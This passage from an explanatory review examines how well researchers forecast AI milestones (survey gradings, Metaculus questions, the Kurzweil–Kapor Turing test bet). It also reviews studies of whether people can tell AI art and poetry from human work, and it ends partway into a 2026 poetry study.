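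The raw medians also suggest that many respondents chose a round number. In the table that Rethink Priorities compiled from the 2016 answers, the median date for a 50% chance is exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 tasks. These include both songs and the recording, as well as assembling any LEGO set, beating the fastest runners in a five-kilometre race with a two-legged robot, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. Researchers who estimated each task separately would be unlikely to arrive at the same year for so many of them.

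### Two gradings of the same forecasts

Rethink Priorities graded the 2016 forecasts in February 2023. Its grader counted a milestone as "feasible" only if somebody had publicly done the task, because outsiders can't tell what a laboratory could do if it tried. The grader acknowledged that this probably undercounts feasible milestones. By this standard, 10 of the 32 milestones had been met, while the respondents had expected about nine by then.

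The grader also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the milestone was reached and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times nearer. When the grader shuffled the dates at random among the milestones, the score was 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which milestones would come first.

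The grader decided that AI had not yet met the essay milestone. A high-school teacher had given two history essays by ChatGPT 9 out of 20 or lower, and a university essay assembled from hand-picked ChatGPT paragraphs had barely passed with 53. The grader also reasoned that if a school essay written entirely by AI had earned high marks, someone would have said so publicly.

The grader's decision that the essay milestone had not been achieved has a noticeable effect on the overall score. The method rounds each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had named, so the essay counts as a 10% forecast. If the grader had marked it as achieved, its squared error would have risen from 0.01 to 0.81 and the overall score from 0.21 to about 0.24, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. The decision would have mattered less if the method had interpolated linearly between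 the named points, because the essay's forecast would then have been nearly 40%.

In June 2023, Alexander published his own grading, using three judges to decide when AI had reached each milestone. They dated the essay milestone to 2023, the same year as the median forecast from 2016. The 2016 respondents had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one milestone, beating the best people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range, because AI still hadn't reached it.

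Rethink Priorities and Alexander graded the essay milestone differently, but both may be right, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, after Rethink Priorities had finished and before Alexander published. Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with five milestones in 2022, but not the essay.

Whether the 2016 respondents were "exactly right" also depends on how their answers are summarized. Alexander used the median answer, 2023. Averaging the respondents' curves gives 2026, the date in the paper's abstract, and by that measure they were three years too pessimistic about the essay.

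The 2022 respondents did much worse. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than they predicted and none on time or later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Their median date for the essay was 2025, two years later than the 2016 median, even though AI had improved a great deal in between.

Some of the nine milestones had already been met when the survey went out in 2022. A program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The respondents expected that milestone in 2027. They expected two others, grouping unfamiliar images and writing simple sorting code, in 2025, though both had been met in 2021.

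Alexander considered whether respondents had assumed that every task on the list was still unsolved, and checked this against the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. That assumption would have been correct for these five, since nobody had done them yet, but respondents still put them four to ten years away. The order of their predictions was also only weakly correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which the tasks were achieved.

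### Poor forecasters or vague milestones

Alexander suspected that respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty, such as six years for something hard but not impossible. A person who does this will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If the task is done in 2023, the first answer looks prescient and the second foolish, though neither reflects any knowledge. The data partly fit this idea. Between the surveys, the dates moved later by a median of three years. They would all have moved six years if respondents had considered only the number of years away, and not at all if respondents had kept their original dates.

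The wording of the milestones is also partly to blame. A researcher who predicted 2027 for the poker milestone may not have heard of Pluribus, or may have thought that beating a group of professionals in an experiment is different from winning a tournament with thousands of entrants. The survey answers don't show which. They also don't show whether a researcher who predicted 2025 for the essay milestone doubted that AI could write a good essay or had a stricter idea of high grades.

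Graders also had trouble judging the milestones. After Alexander commented on its post, Rethink Priorities changed its judgment of two of them, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. One of the two depended on whether "the best human players" of the game StarCraft meant professionals in general or the single best player. Rethink Priorities also debated whether a system that had seen sorting programs during training was still "given only" a description and some examples. Alexander's own tables differ too. The table for 2016 dates speech transcription to 2022 and the reconstruction of a scene from a new camera angle to 2021, while the table for 2022 lists both as not yet achieved.

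We can partly separate the effects of weakly held views and vague wording. Respondents all read the same words about the Top 40 song, so the gap between 27.5% and 50% shows how weakly they held their views. The graders who disagreed about StarCraft were scoring identical forecasts, so their disagreement shows how much the wording leaves open. A single grade for a survey combines both errors, and either can make the forecasters look better or worse than they were.

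The ten-year horizon of the 2016 survey ended in June 2026. A grader could now score the probabilities for the two songs, 27.5% and 60%, without rounding them. To score the Taylor Swift forecast, the grader would have to choose the listeners, the comparison songs and the pass mark, and those choices could determine the result.

### The two-hour test on Metaculus

Forecasting websites can't leave so much open, because they score their users. They need a resolution, which is a decision that a question has come out yes or no under its written rules. The most popular question of this type asks about general AI and contains a demanding version of Turing's test. Matthew Barnett (2020), who later co-wrote the Direct Approach, opened it on the forecasting site Metaculus under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*

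According to Manifold, a prediction market site that copied the question and its criteria, the system must reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. Judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to do their best to expose the machine, so they know that one may be taking part. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed.

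The same system must also do three other things:

- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1970s Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware
- answer at least 90% of the questions in a broad test of academic knowledge, and at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview, counting only its first-choice answer

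The last condition rules out selection.

These rules fix several weaknesses of the survey items. They set the length of the conversation, specify the judges' task and give somebody the authority to decide. They leave open the number of judges, who the human participants should be and what "reliably" means. The question can also resolve much more easily, without any test, if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the criteria. A third route is a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. Whichever comes first counts, so a company's announcement could resolve the question before anyone runs the test.

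The forecasts have moved a lot, so clear rules evidently don't produce steady forecasts. Grace and colleagues record a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In October 2025 the estimate was October 2033. By early December 2026, Metaculus showed April 15, 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters, and the question was still open. Alexander describes an easier question on the same site whose date fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3's release, rose by about 15 years, and then dropped sharply in April 2022.

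The date also depends on the robot, the knowledge questions and the programming, so it is unclear how much of it reflects the conversation. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) covers only the conversation. In October 2025 its estimate was May 2029, more than four years earlier than the estimate for general AI at the time. Only 175 people had forecast it, though, so the gap may partly reflect who took part.

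Questions that resolve on real events have the opposite problem to questions about what is "feasible". A top Metaculus forecaster whom Alexander quotes worried more about whether anybody would run the tests or make the required statement than about whether an AI could pass them all within a decade. A Metaculus date therefore includes a guess about how soon somebody will do this, which the survey respondents were told to ignore.

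Samotsvety (2023), a group of experienced forecasters, tightened a different part of Barnett's version, the human baseline. The machine must match a person in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. That person should also be able to give good answers about tax law or organic chemistry, so a judge can't identify the machine by its expert knowledge alone. Grace and colleagues report that the group's median date was 2043.

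### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

A bet between Ray Kurzweil, who ran the 1990 poetry test, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has the most detailed rules. Kurzweil bet that a machine will pass a Turing test by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet that none will. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports a stake of $20,000, which goes to the winner's chosen charity.

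*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out how the test in the bet is run. A committee of three administers it, with one member for each side of the bet and a third whom those two choose. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with every foil for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. The computer and the foils may invent life stories.

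After the interviews, each judge labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The majority condition makes a lucky pass much rarer than in Feigenbaum's proposal. If each judge has an 80% chance of spotting the machine, it would pass Feigenbaum's test about half the time, but it would fool at least two of three judges only about 10% of the time. Three judges are still very few. Even if the computer were a perfect imitation and every judge guessed which of the four candidates was the machine, it would fail the majority condition in roughly one trial in six, regardless of the rankings.

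The rules also require at least three trials per session but don't state how many the computer must win. If one were enough, a machine that each judge spots 80% of the time would meet the majority condition at least once in three trials about 28% of the time. The committee would have to specify the number in its detailed rules.

Kurzweil and Kapor's rules, unlike the survey items, account for the possibility that the human participants use machines. The rules define a human as a person whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether through an implant or an external computer. This definition applies to both judges and foils, so a judge may not run the answers through detection software and a foil may not get help from a chatbot. In 2002 the restriction guarded against what was then science fiction, but a committee running the test today would have to enforce it.

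The bet remains open until the end of 2029. Kurzweil or any committee member can call for a session before the final one that year, but whoever does so has to pay for it. Kurzweil did not count the pass that organisers announced for the chatbot Eugene Goostman in 2014, and he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real one. Jones and Bergen's result with GPT-4.5 doesn't settle the bet either, since their judges had minutes rather than hours and the rules require the committee's own judges. Forecasters have nevertheless favoured Kurzweil. According to Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a similar test, Metaculus users gave about an 88% chance at the time it opened that an AI would pass the bet's test before 2030.

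## Can viewers and contest judges tell AI art from human art?

Image generators reached the general public in 2022, and within a year AI pictures had won prizes in two contests with human judges. These contests were in effect unplanned acceptance tests, in which no judge had to say who or what had made a picture. Researchers have asked viewers that question directly since the 1960s, and groups of people have scored from 28% to 83% on these identification tests.

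### Three contest entries

In August 2022 the video game designer Jason Allen won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital arts category with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions into images. The fair's guidelines did not mention AI, and the two judges said they chose the picture for its story and its spirit, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*. Allen had named Midjourney when he submitted the piece, but the judges did not know it was an AI program, according to a spokeswoman in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy* (2022). Both judges said they would have given him the prize even if they had known.

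Allen put about 80 hours into his entry. He told the U.S. Copyright Office that he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times before picking one image from a final set of four. He then used Photoshop to remove a crack in the floor and a deformed tower, enlarged the picture with a second AI program and printed it on canvas. The Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023) holds that none of the prompting made him the author of the image Midjourney produced. The prompting still matters to forecasters because the judges saw only one of hundreds of outputs, chosen by someone who wanted to win. Allen also entered three pictures, and only one came first.

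In March 2023 the Sony World Photography Awards gave the creative prize in their open competition to *Pseudomnesia: The Electrician*, a black-and-white image of an older woman embracing a younger one. The press release compared it to family portraits of the 1940s, according to Scientific American's *How This AI Image Won a Major Photography Competition*. Its creator, the Berlin photographer Boris Eldagsen, then refused the prize and said he had made the image with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. He said he had entered to see whether contests were prepared for AI images. In Orato's *Award-winning photographer Boris Eldagsen refused the Sony World Photography Award* (2024), he recalls starting with a one-line prompt for a close-up of two faces from 1940 and developing the picture from there.

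Eldagsen and the organisers disagree about what the judges knew. In an interview for Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* (2023), he says he explained his method as soon as the organisers told him in mid-February that they had selected him. According to Australian Photography's *Artist refuses prize for AI creation at Sony World Photo Awards*, the organisers said they knew about the AI and that the category welcomed experimental techniques. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Photographer refuses top award* (2023) reports that they also told the BBC he had misled them about how much the AI had done. By his own account he told them only after they selected the picture, so the first judges to choose it may well have taken it for a photograph. The organisers later removed it from the exhibition and website.

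In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, a photography contest. It shows a flamingo that seems to have no head because it is bending to scratch its belly. The jury gave the photograph third place and the public voted it first. The organisers disqualified it after Astray revealed that he had taken it with a camera. The jurors had no reason to look for a human-made entry, since the category was for AI images.

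### What a win shows

Allen's win in Colorado is weak evidence that AI art is indistinguishable from human art, because the judges said they would have given him the prize even if they had known the picture was AI work. They compared entries by merit, which people can do while knowing how each entry was made.

A single win is also hard to interpret without knowing how many AI entries lost. The fair published no such figure for 2022, but in 2023 artists had to disclose whether they had used an AI generator, and they had for 19 of the 55 digital entries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023). One of the 19 placed third in the professional division. The winners of both the professional and emerging divisions had used no AI, and Allen, who entered again, missed the top three. If the six top-three places had been assigned at random, AI works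 would have taken about two, so taking one is no evidence that they were worse. It does suggest that AI pictures had no great advantage once many people were entering them.

Contests have since adopted different rules. The Colorado State Fair's *2026 Fine Arts Exhibition Competition and Entry Requirements* (2026) still require disclosure and now list AI art in the digital arts category. The North Carolina State Fair bans AI artwork from its 2026 competition, and Opportunity Iowa's *Contest and Exhibition Guidelines* exclude work that is purely AI-generated or based only on text prompts.

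These rules make contests less useful as tests of AI. Where AI work is banned, it can pass as human only if the entrant breaks the rules. Where artists must disclose it, the judges may find out, and knowing affects their verdict. Chen and colleagues cite a series of experiments in which people liked the same picture less after hearing that AI had made it. A forecaster who waits for an AI picture to win a major prize is therefore partly waiting for a contest that allows AI work and doesn't tell its judges which entries are AI-made.

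### A Mondrian and a computer

In *Human or Machine*, Noll (1966) ran what he later called "a crude Turing test". He programmed a computer to imitate Piet Mondrian's *Composition With Lines* (1917), a picture made of short black bars. The program scattered bars at random within a circle, made each one horizontal or vertical with equal probability, and shortened those near the top, as Mondrian had done. Noll adjusted the program by trial and error until the effect was similar to Mondrian's. The photographs of the two pictures differed in quality, so he photocopied both to remove that clue.

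He then showed the pair to 100 people, 98 of whom worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and asked which picture the computer had made and which they preferred. Only 28 identified the computer's picture, and 59 preferred it.

The 28% score shows that viewers saw a difference between the two pictures but drew the wrong conclusion from it, since guessing would produce 28 or fewer correct answers out of 100 less than once in 10,000 tries. Mondrian's bars were more orderly, and many people expected a computer to be orderly. If Noll had told the viewers the right answer and shown them a second pair of the same kind, they might have done very well. He expected that more programming would eventually produce a pair that nobody could tell apart.

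Technical staff did better than clerks, typists and secretaries (35% against 13%). Noll thought this difference was overwhelming and reported a chi-square statistic of 149.8, but that statistic cannot exceed 100 in a two-by-two table of 100 people. Recalculating it from his percentages gives about 5. That is still significant at the usual 5% level, but it is much weaker evidence that knowing about computers helped. Few participants had any artistic training, and Noll warned that artists might have answered differently.

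### Artists and software

In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) tested whether artists could tell AI images from human art. They collected 280 works from 53 artists in seven styles, including anime, oil painting and photography. A captioning program described 70 of the works, and five image generators each made one picture from each caption, producing 350 AI pictures with similar subjects. The researchers cropped out signatures. Each participant rated 20 pictures, one at a time, on a five-point scale from certainly human to certainly AI. The researchers left out "not sure" answers and any picture that a participant had seen before.

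| Who judged | Correct | Human works called AI | AI works called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 people recruited online, mostly non-artists | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| 3,803 professional artists | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| 13 artists known for spotting AI images | 83% | 21% | 15% |
| Hive (detection software) | 98% | 0% | 3% |
| Optic (detection software) | 91% | 24% | 1% |
| Illuminarty (detection software) | 73% | 67% | 5% |

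The non-artists tested by Ha and colleagues had a weak ability to tell AI art from human art, since 177 people with up to 20 answers each would almost never average 59% by luck. Ha and colleagues nevertheless conclude that non-artists cannot tell the difference. The d′ values for the three groups of people are about 0.5, 1.4 and 1.9. The figure for the 13 specialists is the least certain because they gave at most 260 answers in total. The researchers invited them because of their record of spotting AI images, so their 83% is closer to what a very good judge can do than to what artists in general can do.

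The specialists explained their choices on the six AI pictures that had fooled the largest number of professional artists. Many of the clues they noticed concerned how materials behave. Watercolour is transparent, so a painter can't lay white over dark, but one AI watercolour had white strokes over dark quills. An AI sketch mixed the marks of pencil and charcoal, which artists rarely combine. Unlike a hand with six fingers, these clues take training that most viewers don't have.

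Careful attention to detail also led the specialists to mistake some human work for AI art. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of place. They took this as a sign of AI, but the human painter had made a mistake. The specialists wrongly labeled about one in five human works as AI, only slightly fewer than ordinary professionals did.

Detection also depended on which generator made the picture. Professional artists caught 84% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL but only 62% of those from Midjourney's version 6. The specialists did worst on Adobe's Firefly, then the newest of the five generators, at 65%. Ha and colleagues suggest that the specialists had learned the patterns of the popular generators but were not yet used to Firefly's. If so, part of an expert's skill goes out of date with each new generator, although experts can learn the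 new patterns.

Hive, the detection software, did best on untouched images, with 98% accuracy. That means the AI pictures differed from the human ones by a total variation distance of about 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, even though most people could barely see the difference. Hive did worse when Ha and colleagues altered pictures with Glaze, a tool that makes nearly invisible changes to protect artists from imitation. It then caught only about 70% of the AI pictures, down from 97%. In a separate comparison on such altered pictures, the specialists missed 9% of the AI works and Hive missed 21%. Ha and colleagues recommend using both. Combining one specialist with Hive raised accuracy on altered pictures from 87% to 93%, but lowered it on untouched ones from 98% to 92% because the specialist mistook some human works for AI.

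### Alexander's fifty pictures

*How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* describes a test from autumn 2024 in which Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to sort 50 pictures into human and AI. The 24 human works ranged from a fifteenth-century picture of a saint to recent digital illustrations and included a Gauguin and a Basquiat. Most of the 26 AI pictures came from people who make AI art, including 17 from Jack Galler and Ryan Wise.

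Alexander discarded AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands and avoided most pictures in the glossy style that people associate with DALL-E. He also avoided human pop art and human works with text or tangled poses, because AI did these badly and including them would have revealed a human artist. He says the test therefore measures whether people can identify AI art from subtle differences in style and quality, which is harder than identifying the AI images they usually see.

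The median score was 60%. Respondents judged 42% of the AI pictures and 63% of the human ones to be human work, so they had some skill but not much. They relied heavily on style, although Alexander had warned them not to. Given equal numbers of AI and human pictures in each style, they would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century-style pictures human, but only 31% of the digital art. The majority judged every Impressionist picture to be human work except the Gauguin, the only one a person had painted. Sixty per cent attributed a painting by Ingres to AI, perhaps because the Greek lettering on its temple looks like gibberish if read as English.

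Five of the 11,123 respondents got 49 pictures right. Someone with a 60% chance on each picture would do that less than once in three billion attempts, so luck can't explain these scores. The five may be exceptionally skilled, but the anonymous data cannot rule out that they recognised or looked up some of the works, or took the test more than once.

Alexander suspected that some people are especially good at spotting AI art, partly because a friend, a hobbyist digital artist, had criticised an AI picture called *Ancient Gate* for ornaments that had no logic and details that stopped halfway. Her analysis is persuasive, but the picture was a poor test of her ability because around nine in ten respondents also identified it as AI work.

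The journalist Max Read argued in his newsletter, Read Max, that Alexander had "stacked the deck" by pairing the AI images that most resemble human art with the human art that most resembles AI images. He also pointed out that people were judging compressed photographs of paintings. Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* is roughly twelve feet by sixteen, and its size and surface are part of the work. In his view, the test showed that AI can imitate a small reproduction of a painting well enough to please the readers of one blog.

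Read did not dispute that AI images are hard to spot, and doubted that he would have scored much better than average. He found the works of esteemed artists fairly easy to pick out, and was unsure mostly about pictures he considered bad, whether a person or an AI had made them. If he is right, the result depends heavily on which human art is used for comparison, and a single accuracy figure for all 50 pictures does not show this. But Read had seen much of the answer key before he looked at the pictures, so his impression is weak evidence of how someone who hadn't seen it would do.

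### What expertise is worth

Lay viewers scored about the same in the two 2024 tests, at 59% and 60%, but professional artists averaged 75% in Ha and colleagues' test and 66% in Alexander's. Out of 50 pictures, professionals would therefore identify about eight more correctly than lay viewers in the first test and three more in the second.

The difference may come from Alexander's selection of images, which removed the kind of flaws that artists are good at noticing. Ha and colleagues' artists also volunteered for a study about detecting AI, could answer "not sure" without penalty, and judged different pictures, and any of these could also explain the difference. Selection is still the most natural explanation, and if it is right, the claim that experts can tell AI art from human art applies mostly to unselected images.

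Experience with AI images helped nearly as much as experience with art. Chen and colleagues report that in Alexander's data, people who called art their job or greatest passion scored 67%, people who regularly made or critiqued AI images scored 65%, and people with no knowledge of human art scored 59%. So an "expert" in a milestone about pictures could reasonably be a painter or a heavy user of Midjourney. Either would usually beat the public but still misjudge about a third of carefully chosen pictures.

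### Pairs and single pictures

In a 2025 study, Gajewska tested whether 46 Polish master's students of cognitive science or computer science could identify AI images, all of which came from DALL-E 2, a 2022 system. When the students saw an AI picture beside a human one, they identified the AI picture 75% of the time. When they saw one picture at a time, they were right 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Gajewska concludes that whether a machine passes depends on the format of the test.

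Format matters, but probably less than these figures suggest. Under the usual model, a judge who is right on 75% of pairs should be right on about 68% of single pictures. The rest of the drop probably comes from the pictures, because the two tasks used different ones. There were only three single pictures, and 78% of the students misjudged one of them, an AI image in the style of Edward Hopper of a melancholy puppy in a diner. Without it, the average on single pictures would have been 59%. One of the five pairs, Klimt's *The Kiss* and an AI variation on it, was also unusually easy. On that pair, 93.5% of the students chose correctly, probably because many already knew the painting.

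Before the identification tasks, the students rated Allen's prize-winning picture 3.9 out of 5 and a 1621 interior by the Flemish painter Willem van Haecht 2.7. In a second comparison, they rated the human picture higher, 3.4 to 3.0. Two pictures of each kind are too few to show how people rate AI art in general.

The newest evidence on images remains mixed. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which viewers identified AI artworks with moderate accuracy. It also reviews a large study across several countries in which people often did no better than chance on images, audio and text. The image studies in Ramos's review were just as mixed. With both old and new pictures, viewers have usually shown either a slight ability to tell AI art from human art or none that the study was large enough to detect.

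### Liking a picture and believing that a person made it

Alexander also asked his respondents to name their favourite picture. The two most popular were both by AI, and the favourite overall was Galler's image of a riverside café. Read called it "art for a dentist's office" and argued that AI images please people because they are comforting and easy to understand. The preference for AI pictures was slight, as they made up 56% of all favourites and 52% of the pictures on offer.

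In October 2026, Chen and colleagues used the same responses to test whether liking a picture goes with believing that a person made it. For each of the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged its source, they compared that judgment with the one predicted by the person's general tendency to call pictures human and everyone else's judgments of the picture. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite. They called their own favourites human 77% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human 55% of the time.

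People were more likely to judge a picture to be human-made if they loved it, and this held for all 50 pictures. They were about 21 points more accurate on human pictures they loved and about 21 points less accurate on AI pictures they loved. Recognising famous paintings doesn't explain the pattern, because it was just as strong among people who had seen none of the pictures before. It is almost entirely response bias, meaning a greater tendency to answer "human", with only a small gain in sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of art apart.

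The respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art were the most accurate group overall, at 64%, but 47% of them still chose an AI picture as their favourite. Four in five of that 47% believed a person had made it.

Chen and colleagues cannot say whether people infer that a picture that moves them had a human maker, or enjoy a picture more because they already believe a person made it. The second explanation is possible because respondents named their favourite after judging all the pictures. If the first is right, a company could improve its score in an identification test by submitting prettier pictures that are no more like human work. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues propose giving viewers an unrelated reason to feel good, pointing it out to them, and seeing whether they then become less inclined to credit a human for the pictures they like.

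## Can readers tell AI poetry and fiction from human writing?

Most readers cannot tell a recent AI poem from a human one, and in the largest experiment they did slightly worse than chance. Readers with literary training are more critical. Young professional writers strongly preferred human fiction to the work of three 2024 language models, but they preferred the AI fiction after researchers trained one of those models further on an author's books.

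### Sonnets and stories at Dartmouth

In 2016 Dartmouth College held the first of its Turing Tests in the Creative Arts, with contests for sonnets, short stories and dance music. Entrants sent in programs instead of finished works. The rules in Dartmouth's *PoetiX* gave each program a noun or noun phrase, such as "wedding" or "violin case", and 24 hours to write a sonnet in iambic pentameter with one of the two traditional rhyme schemes. Each program also had to be able to write an effectively unlimited number of other sonnets. Dartmouth's *DigiLit* asked for stories of up to 7,000 words, at the level of a well-regarded creative writing course or *The New Yorker*.

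These rules prevented anyone from picking out a program's best work. The organisers screened the programs, but then mixed whatever each finalist wrote in response to two nouns with human work and gave the collection to three judges. A program passed if a majority of them took one of its works for a human's.

No program passed the sonnet or story test in the results published by Dartmouth (2016). Each of the three sonnet judges read six human and four machine sonnets and labelled all ten correctly. A judge who guessed would do that about once in 1,000 attempts, so three judges were enough to show that these machine poems could be told from human ones. The story judges each read eight human and three machine stories, and one judge mistook one machine story for human work.

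The winning program in Dartmouth's sonnet contest could handle rhyme and meter, but the noun "wave" led it to write "Surrounded by a sin Omega T", which includes a mathematical formula for a wave. *Dartmouth contest shows computers aren't such good poets* (2016) quotes one of the judges, the Pulitzer Prize-winning author Louis Menand, on "uses of language that were just a little off". The contest's co-founder Dan Rockmore added that the judges were trying to spot machines, unlike someone reading the verse in a greetings card.

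The organisers made the story contest much easier the next year. Dartmouth's *DigiLit 2017* required a program only to write a 300- to 500-word ending for a story it received, but nobody entered. Dartmouth's *Awards Announced for 2017 Turing Tests in Creative Arts* (2017) reports that the only entry in any category to convince most of its judges was a program that accompanied musicians. The sonnet prize still carried the description "indistinguishable from human poetry", although the winner had not met that standard. For 2018 the organisers added judgements of quality in some categories. Rockmore explains in Dartmouth's *New Turing Tests* (2017) that artists who work with computers had told him to ask whether a work is interesting, not only whether it resembles a human's.

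### The best of several poems

Language models soon overtook these programs. *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) tested whether members of the public could tell poems by GPT-2, a model released in 2019, from human ones. They read ten pairs of poems, each with one human poem and one by GPT-2 that began with the same two lines, and could win €0.50 for a right answer.

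The human poets in the first experiment were amateurs who had just received the opening lines, and the researchers chose which of GPT-2's poems to use. Judges picked out the human poem 50.2% of the time. The human poems in the second experiment were by professionals, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse. The 89 judges assigned randomly drawn GPT-2 poems were right 65.5% of the time, and the 96 assigned the researchers' favourites were right 53.7% of the time.

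The evidence for a drop in accuracy between the groups is strong. The evidence that judges could not detect the chosen poems is weaker, because their 53.7% accuracy is still above chance. The 90% interval around it, about 50% to 57%, is too wide to show that accuracy was within five points of guessing. Judges who could name the poets did better, so memory also helped some of them.

Selecting the best GPT-2 poems made them more popular and harder to spot. When other judges were asked which poem they liked more, they chose the professional's over a random GPT-2 poem 67% of the time and over a selected one 62% of the time. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, cites a similar experiment with haiku. Readers could not tell AI haiku from human ones, and they gave the highest marks for beauty to AI haiku in which a person had intervened.

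### Ten poets and ChatGPT

In their 2024 paper, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery used AI poems that no one had selected for quality. They took five fairly short and not especially famous poems by each of ten poets, who ranged from Geoffrey Chaucer and William Shakespeare to Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 model, for a short poem in the style of each poet and kept the first five results.

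In one experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a named poet and five AI imitations of that poet, and judged which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, and guessing would almost never produce a figure that low over 16,340 judgements. They judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the poets' own, and PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* reports that the five poems least often judged human-written were all by real poets.

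Like the viewers of Noll's false Mondrian, these readers noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so "indistinguishable" is not quite the right word. The effect was small, with a d′ of about −0.17 for an unbiased judge, but a reader who reversed every answer would have beaten chance.

Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, half of them by AI, on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm, originality and wit. According to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, the researchers told one group that people had written the poems, told another that AI had, and told a third nothing. The third group rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

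Porter and Machery think that ease of reading explains both results. ChatGPT's poems convey one mood or theme plainly, while a poem by Eliot may need several readings. When readers explained their answers, they used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. They also expected to prefer human poetry, so they assumed that the poems they enjoyed were written by people. Chen and colleagues found that people viewing pictures were also more likely to attribute the ones they liked to a person.

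### Are ChatGPT's poems really hard to spot?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied within days with *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), which accepts the explanation about ease of reading but rejects the title of the paper it answers. Davis read all fifty AI poems and found no original thought or phrase, with one arguable exception. He also found that, apart from those imitating Shakespeare, the poems did not resemble their poets' styles. Nearly all were in strict alternating metre, and 42 were in four-line stanzas.

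He then wrote a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time on both the AI poems and the human ones. The only human poems it misclassifies are one by Ginsberg and Shakespeare's own five sonnets. On this collection, then, the total variation distance between the two sources is at least about 0.76, although the human readers did worse than chance.

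Davis made up the rule after reading the poems, so some of its success comes from hindsight. It correctly classified 85% of 702 human poems in an anthology, but he did not test it on new AI poems. A user could defeat it by asking ChatGPT for free verse. The rule shows that it was possible to tell these poems apart, but it would be a poor detector of later AI poems.

Ninety per cent of the readers in Porter and Machery's study read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds did not know their assigned poet at all. This inexperience does not seem to explain the result, because the more experienced readers did no better. Around 150 people read poetry more often than a few times a year, which is enough to reveal a large advantage if there were one. They were regular readers, not poets or critics, so the study provides little evidence about experts. Davis predicts that ordinary readers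 would score very highly after seeing five examples each of AI and human poetry. That is plausible, since his rule takes a minute to learn, but he did not run the experiment because he thought the difference too obvious.

His complaint about the choice of poets is harder to answer, since most of the ten did not write for a mass audience. He suggests repeating the experiment with Longfellow, Tennyson, Kipling, Frost or Dorothy Parker, which would test both the result and whether ease of reading explains it. If readers rated plain human poems as highly as ChatGPT's, and called them human as often, that would support this explanation, but if they still preferred ChatGPT's, there would have to be another one. The 2024 data cannot separate the two possibilities because nearly all the easy poems were by AI.

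He also found that two of the AI poems copied human work. An AI "Chaucer" poem is the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing, and an AI "Dickinson" poem begins with a whole stanza of hers. Readers who called these human were partly right. But two poems in a hundred can shift the overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the readers were more than three points below chance.

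### Two poets and fifty students

Keith Holyoak, a cognitive psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a published poet, put this question to experts in *Human versus artificial creativity* (2026). Two months after his house burned down, he heard a dying prince in a television series speak of searching the ashes of his mistakes for "a few golden specks of happiness". He spent three and a half months writing a poem based on those words, "The Sifter". He then gave the same words to GPT-5, a 2025 model, which wrote a rhymed, metrical poem in a few seconds.

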